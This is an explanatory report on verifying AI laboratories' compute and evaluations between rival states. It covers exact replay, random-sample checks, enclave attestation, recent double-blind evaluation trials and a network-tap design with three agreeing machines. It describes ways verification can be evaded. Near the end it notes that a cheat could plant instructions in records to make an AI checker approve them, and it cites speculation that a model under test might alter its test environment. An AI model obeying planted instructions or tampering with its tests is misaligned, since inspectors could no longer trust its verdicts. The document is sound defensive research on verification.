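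A checker could instead require an exact match if the laboratory makes its computations repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab did this in September 2025 by rewriting the basic chip routines so that batch size no longer affected the results. The eight-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B then gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. The change reduced the server's throughput by 61.5%, a loss that another team later cut to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a way to keep the fast routines. The server generates text as usual, replays it in batches of a fixed shape, and releases only the tokens that match. When a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did.

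If a computation can be replayed exactly, a cheat cannot pass off altered results as rounding error. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by having independent parties repeat a computation, where a single bit that differed between honest runs would make an honest disagreement look like fraud. Exact replay requires the checker to use the same hardware and software as the laboratory, and two rival states may not want to run the same chips. If they use different chips, they have to rely on statistical thresholds, which leave room for cheating.

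### Who sees the data

Anyone who repeats the laboratory's work needs its weights, its customers' requests and the seeds, so re-execution provides integrity but no confidentiality. In the running example, an inspectorate that re-ran the test on its own computers would have a copy of the model. Song raises the same objection on behalf of ordinary customers of closed models, who never have the weights. Two parties that distrust each other can use re-execution only on a machine that both accept, and confidentiality then depends entirely on that machine.

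Checks that require less computation have versions of the same problem. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to all its intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens one randomly chosen path through the network, which the client checks in about 12 milliseconds. Each opening contains the weights along that path, so a curious client could collect a little more of the model with every check. *Maverick* uses secret random combinations of the weights, like the 52 and 40 above, to let a customer of Llama 4 check replies with 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of 400, with no extra work for the server. But someone has to calculate the combinations from the weights, which is easy for an open model and hard to arrange for a secret one.

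Secrecy can sometimes help integrity. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) turns methods for private inference into low-overhead checks on the provider. In general, such checks should work because a server that can't read the questions can't tell planted ones from real ones, so it can't behave honestly only when it is being tested. But whoever is checking must know what the model should return for a planted question, and an inspectorate usually doesn't know this for a laboratory's secret model.

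### How many checks are enough

Proofs and reruns both take too much computing to apply to everything, so a verifier would check a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the records breaks the rule and the verifier checks n of them. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

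If 1% of the records break the rule, 300 checks catch a violation with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. If only 0.1% do, 300 checks catch one about 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of records that break the rule. The total number of records hardly matters when it is large, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million.

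Re-running a random sample works well when cheating requires a lot of computation, as secret training does, but badly when one act is enough. If one request in a million asks for help with a weapon, the verifier would have to check 950,000 requests for a 95% chance of finding it. In the laboratory's test, lowering a score from 70 to 50 means falsifying 20 of the 100 answers, and an inspectorate that re-runs 14 of them will catch this more than 95% of the time. Lowering a score from 51 to 50 takes only one false answer, which 14 reruns would find 14% of the time.

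The formula holds only under three conditions. First, the sample has to be chosen at random, outside the laboratory's control. Proof systems that work without a live verifier derive the sample from a hash of the laboratory's commitment, so the laboratory can change a trivial detail, get a new sample and try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of going undetected, the laboratory will succeed after about 20 attempts on average. Song therefore allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. At the default tolerance, each sample halves a cheat's chances, so 105 samples reduce them to 2<sup>−105</sup> per attempt, or about 2<sup>−41</sup> over all 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. Song uses three separate groups of 105 samples, or 315 in total. When an outsider supplies the random seed, 153 are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

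Second, the laboratory has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will pick. Otherwise it could repair the chosen records and leave the rest. The formula also covers only recorded work, so 300 clean checks in declared data centres provide no evidence about an undeclared one.

Third, each check must detect a violation whenever the record contains one. If checks detect only half of the violations they examine, the effective rate falls from p to p/2, and 300 checks of records with a 1% violation rate have a 78% chance of finding at least one violation instead of 95%.

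False alarms are also a problem. With 98% of honest tokens matching, a verifier who treated every mismatch as cheating would find about six false cases among 300 honest tokens, which is why Karvonen and colleagues average over many tokens. Even if only 0.1% of honest records failed a check, because of a faulty chip or a software bug, 300 checks would raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Cankaya worries that a cheater could blame every discovery on such faults, while a verifier who called every fault a violation would soon wreck the agreement. He wants the two sides to measure the usual faults in advance and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends by establishing either an error or bad faith.

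## Attested hardware and jointly checked machines

To rerun a laboratory's work safely, a verifier needs a machine that neither side can use to spy or cheat. There are two main ways to provide one. An enclave relies on a processor that encrypts its own memory and signs a statement about the software it has loaded. A 2026 design from MIRI instead runs the same work on several machines from different suppliers and releases a result only if all their outputs match.

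### What an enclave's signature covers

An enclave uses different keys for confidentiality and integrity. For confidentiality, the processor creates a temporary key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything it writes to the memory chips, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who reads the memory sees only encrypted data. However, the operator can still observe which parts of the memory the processor uses, as MIRI's post on enclaves notes, and these patterns can reveal secrets.

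The evidence of integrity comes from a second key, which is permanent. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip then signs the hashes. Before the inspectorate sends any questions, it checks the signed report:

1. It sends the enclave a new random number, which the report must include, so that the laboratory cannot reuse an old report.
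2. It checks the signature against certificates that the manufacturer publishes.
3. It compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. It takes from the report a public key that the enclave created at start-up, and uses it to set up an encrypted connection to that enclave.

For step 3, the inspectorate has to know which hashes to expect. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Without them, the inspectorate can tell that the program hasn't changed since last time, but not what it does.

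The signature covers only what the designers chose to hash. Programs often read settings when they start, and according to MIRI's post, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed unhashed settings as a source of weaknesses when it audited WhatsApp's enclave system. If the test program read the number of questions from an unhashed setting, the laboratory could lower the model's score by changing that number from 100 to 60, and every hash would still match.

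The weights need their own hash, and if it doesn't cover how they are arranged, it can match two different models. Suppose it covers only the values 2, 5, 4 and 1, in that order. If the program reads them as the rows (2, 5) and (4, 1), a question represented by 8 and 3 gives 31 and 35. If it reads them as columns, the same question gives 28 and 43. The laboratory could switch between the two models without changing the hash.

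The hashes also describe the software only as it was at start-up, so the report stays the same if someone later exploits a flaw in the operating system to replace the test program. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model under test tried to alter its test environment, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. That would require continuing to measure the software while it runs.

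Finally, each report covers one virtual machine, and the operator can start a second one beside it that produces no report. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the operator diverts 1% of their capacity to a hidden virtual machine. That machine would complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 116 days, and every report from the declared machines would still be genuine.

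### Whose honesty the signature depends on

The manufacturer's root key certifies the key of every chip, so anyone who can use it can certify a new key and sign a report for software that never ran, without owning a chip. The manufacturer also writes the processor's lowest-level firmware, which outsiders cannot rebuild from source. Trask and colleagues point to two safeguards. All customers get the same firmware, so an operator cannot give one victim a special version. The report is also tied to the firmware's version, so users can reject old versions with known flaws.

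Enclaves are meant to protect users from whoever operates the machine. Trask and colleagues write that an operator would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the guarantees, but this holds only if the operator can't extract the keys. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of an AI verification meeting that the research group FAR.AI helped organise, finds that current products typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

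Someone trustworthy also has to review the software, because an enclave will run any approved program, even one that copies the test questions to the laboratory's server.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2 as a stand-in for its secret models, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. The test ran in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support enclaves. Each side also provided a fake version of its asset, so that a researcher could write and try out the test code without access to the real one. Both sides then reviewed and signed all the code, and the enclave sent the result only to the researcher who had started the job.

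The attestation covered every layer from the firmware to the application. The participants trusted Nvidia and Microsoft to check it, though in principle anyone could run the checking service. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

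In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests in which each side kept information from the other. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the software that runs the model, and a machine in its own cloud with one H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the unreleased AILuminate questions, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators never saw the weights. Trask and colleagues do not report how the model scored.

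The chips attested to a set of software that included OpenMined's program PySyft and Google's software for running Gemini, but AVERI took several things on trust:

- *Google's code.* OpenMined's method lets a company black out parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as addition, that cannot send data out of the enclave. Google's team judged that rewriting all of Gemini's software this way would take too much engineering. Some of the code therefore went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted.
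- *The operating system.* Google publishes the expected hashes and the source code, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact file, because each build uses private signing keys.
- *The attestation.* Google's own services signed the report and checked it.

Isaac and colleagues write that the method makes it possible to "cryptographically verify" that the data and the model stay private. But Google wrote the hidden code, ran the cloud and checked the attestation, so AVERI still relied partly on Google to keep the questions secret.

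A complete check against the list of approved functions would have protected confidentiality better than integrity. A function that multiplies numbers cannot leak the questions, but hidden code could use it to multiply the score of every dangerous answer by zero, so that the model never gives one. AVERI could reasonably assume that Google hadn't done this because Google had volunteered for the test, but an inspectorate couldn't assume the same of a laboratory it suspected.

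Enclaves add so little computing overhead that it is not the main obstacle to using them. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. Enclaves are not yet practical for the largest models, because these do not fit on one chip and a cluster of enclaves could leak information through the timing of messages between its chips.

### Enclaves between great powers

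Scepticism about enclaves is greater when the parties are rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the confidentiality offered by enclaves is "not likely to be secure against all state-level capabilities". Harack, who took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief, shares this doubt.

Suppose the United States and China agree to test each other's models in enclaves. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips in these trials, are all American. When China inspects an American laboratory, it has to assume that the US government could obtain a manufacturer's key and sign a report for a test that never ran. The United States has more reason to trust the manufacturers when it inspects a Chinese laboratory, but the machine is in a building China controls, and Chinese engineers may have had years to practise attacking identical chips. In both cases, the inspecting state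 could receive a false score, and the inspected state could read the test questions.

The UN board says rivals would need to audit the hardware and software together to build confidence that nobody had hidden a back door. Its experts disagreed widely about whether AI chips could ever verify claims between states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation from inside an adversary's data centre is probably not enough on its own, and that outside measurements, such as power use, are harder to fake in some ways.

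Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites one estimate that usage meters for chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus another four years before enough chips have them. He also argues that inspectors only need hardware that shows when somebody has tampered with it, even if it cannot prevent all tampering.

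Two publications from MIRI disagree about how to respond. The post on enclaves, by a fellow writing in a personal capacity, argues for improving them. Companies already want enclaves for private AI services, so commercial demand will fund much of the work, and several projects now publish chip designs that anyone can inspect. The author concedes that companies gain little from making their products withstand the most extreme adversaries, and calls manufacturers' control of the keys "a major sore point".

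Cankaya thinks the field should largely give up on chips that rival states can both trust. He points out that researchers have altered chips in ways that even an electron microscope can hardly detect, and that arms-control engineers spent three decades on shared electronics for warhead inspections with little success beyond the simplest circuits. An open design helps against design flaws, but a state also has to know that the factory followed the design. Nobody can yet check that for an advanced chip, which favours Cankaya's position for any treaty in the next few years.

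### Recording the traffic

Cankaya's alternative uses existing equipment, and each state has to trust only processors made by its own side. Suppose State A runs a data centre that State B wants to check. A network tap, a small device with no software, copies all traffic in both directions on the cable into a group of a few hundred AI chips. It hashes the copied data in blocks, without any information about where one customer's request ends and the next begins, and sends only the hashes to State B.

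State B's engineers built the tap, so State A worries that it might smuggle data out. An optical splitter therefore sends State A an identical copy of the tap's output. State A computes hashes from its own recording and checks that they match the tap's. The tap sends no timestamps, because State A cannot check their last digits. If a tap could choose the last three digits of each timestamp, it could hide a number from 0 to 999 with every hash. Instead, both states record when the hashes arrive.

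The light in the fibre could also carry a hidden signal, for example in tiny timing changes. State A therefore passes the hashes through its own gateway, which converts the light to electricity and back, and sends them on in batches or at random times. Since State A could alter the hashes there, another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to State B's tap, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

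Hashes of predictable traffic would need a random number mixed in, as the commitment to a test score did. State A keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and lists what it claims each group of hashes represents. For example, it might list hashes 501 to 560 as the reply to one customer.

### Three machines that must agree

State B later picks records at random, say hashes 501 to 560, and sends its choice over a one-way link into a small, isolated set of computers inside State A's data centre. State A must then supply the matching data, and it fails the check if the data is missing or gives different hashes.

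The isolated room holds at least three small clusters with different hardware, software and suppliers. State A trusts one, State B another, and a third party a third. Each cluster receives the same data, checks it against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the computation broke a rule. Splitters copy each cluster's output for comparison. A result leaves the room only if all the outputs match, and both states receive it. If no rule was broken, the result contains only the hashes that State B asked about. If one was, the result could also include a pointer to the suspicious hashes.

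Because the rule requires unanimity instead of a majority, each state needs to trust only its own cluster. A false pass cannot get out, because State B's cluster would have to produce it too. State B's cluster can read State A's weights and customer data but cannot send them out, because State A's cluster would not produce the same output. Both conclusions hold even if the other two clusters are entirely corrupt, provided that data has no other way out of the room.

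| Step | What protects State A's secrets | What protects State B from a false result | What depends on physical guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tap hashes the traffic | Only hashes leave, and State A recomputes them | State A cannot change the record afterwards | All traffic passes through the tap |
| The hashes travel to State B | State A's gateway removes hidden signals | The tap compares the forwarded hashes with its own | Nobody replaces the cables or splitters |
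| State B picks records | State A monitors the one-way link, and the data stays in the building | State A does not know in advance which records State B will pick | The link stays one-way |
| Three clusters repeat the work | No cluster has an outside connection | State B's cluster does its own check | Nobody tampers with the clusters or adds a transmitter |
| The result leaves | State A's cluster must produce the same short message | State B's cluster must produce it too | The room has no other exit |

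Each state still needs a processor that it can trust to resist its rival's hackers, and powerful AI chips are too complex for that. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into a very simple device that gives instructions and makes comparisons, and a fast commercial chip that does the arithmetic. Suppose State A claims that 12 × 8 = 97. State B's simple device sends its fast chip the 12 and the 8, but not the 97, so even if State A had corrupted that chip, it would have no false answer to copy. State A could in theory have rigged its own chips and State B's fast chip to make the same mistake, but the other clusters use chips from different suppliers.

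The clusters' chips round differently, but their answers must match exactly. Cankaya argues that software can reproduce another chip's rounding if the operator records a few facts about how the work ran. Only one of these facts, the number of requests in each batch, changes from moment to moment. He has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in a proof of concept that is not yet efficient.

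Unanimity also lets any participant block a result. State B's cluster could fail on purpose whenever it found a certain fact in State A's data, and the missing result would reveal one bit. Over 20 audits, the pattern of failures and normal results could carry 20 bits, enough to identify one customer among a million. Cankaya proposes that the states agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate before they investigate.

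### What the guards have to watch

The design relies on guards, cables and walls instead of trust in a chip maker. Inspectors would continuously watch who enters the data centre, which devices they touch and how the taps are wired. State B would install radio and sound sensors that could send only an alarm. Inspectors would also take randomly chosen splitters and one-way links to a laboratory and cut them open if necessary, since glass has no circuits in which to hide a function.

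Cankaya expects the guards to be able to hold any hidden channel from the servers to less than a few thousand bits per second, though he doesn't think they can block every one. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out a model with 400 billion one-byte weights would take about a century. But a token of text takes roughly 16 bits, so the same channel could carry about 5.4 million tokens a day, which would be plenty for a secret project that needed only a model's answers. Such a project might still be detected because some of the chips' working time would be unaccounted for.

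The isolated room needs much stricter protection because it holds State B's programmable computers along with State A's secrets, and a leak of just a few bits could matter. Its equipment may fill only three server racks, so this level of protection is more realistic for the room than for a whole data centre.

State B could also test a server's memory by filling it with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces against a deadline. Reading the data from the server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds. A server that answers correctly and on time has no room left for an undeclared model. Nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can measure this difference in timing reliably.

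### Neutral data centres

The UN board also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. State A would bring its model to the shared site, where State B could check that the agreed program ran on the agreed data. Cankaya considers a similar arrangement, in which a few shared rooms would serve many data centres. There would be fewer places to guard, but State A's secrets would have to leave its own buildings.

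| | Enclave | Three clusters in State A's building | Neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where State A's secrets go | Into a chip that somebody else made | Nowhere outside the building | To a shared site |
| Source of confidentiality | Encrypted memory | Isolation and comparison of outputs | Joint guarding |
| Source of integrity | A signed list of hashes | Each state's own cluster | Joint control of the machines |
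| Whom each state must trust | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | Its own cluster and the guards | The guards, the host country and the chip makers |
| Readiness | In commercial use | A design on paper | A proposal |

Joint guards can stop people from tampering with the machines after they arrive, but not from selling the site a rigged chip. A jointly guarded neutral site and clusters from different suppliers therefore work better together. The choice of host country also matters, because the host could seize the building and every secret the parties had brought there.

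### Unsolved engineering problems

Cankaya published his design as a draft and asked specialists to find its mistakes. He hasn't settled where State B's end of the system would be, or how to stop State A from cutting the link and blaming a fault. If a tap's processors disagree, they need to raise an alarm that neither state can block or fake. He also leaves open how to install the equipment securely and how to power it, since power lines can carry hidden signals.

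The taps raise several further problems:

- Data centre cables carry a lot besides questions and answers, such as file transfers and administrators' commands. Nobody has established whether a checker could account for everything that leaves the servers.
- The device that strips hidden signals out of network traffic exists only as a programmable prototype, and a treaty would probably need one with its functions fixed in hardware.
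- Engineers still have to show that splitters work reliably on the fastest cables. Without them, inspectors could not easily monitor the heavy traffic between chips during training.

Checking some rules, such as a ban on helping with weapons, requires understanding what the records mean. Cankaya would let an AI system in the isolated room read the sampled records and return a verdict, but a cheat could plant instructions in the records telling the AI to approve them.

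In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. This could solve part of the security problem, and it became much cheaper in 2026. At the AViD workshop, Adam Chlipala of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discussed how it could help eliminate flaws in software and hardware. Cankaya had limited the critical tasks to very small devices partly because only simple logic was practical to verify. He cites a prototype that checks a processor's results before releasing them and needs only 3,543 lines of hardware description. With cheaper proofs, engineers could verify larger parts, such as the software that reassembles network traffic or an enclave's operating system.

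State B could accept a program that State A wrote if the program came with a proof that State B could check on its own computer. A proof only covers what its specification mentions, so a proof that a marking program never crashes doesn't show that the program adds up the points correctly. The proof also applies only to the program or the chip's design, and a factory can still build a chip that departs from the design.
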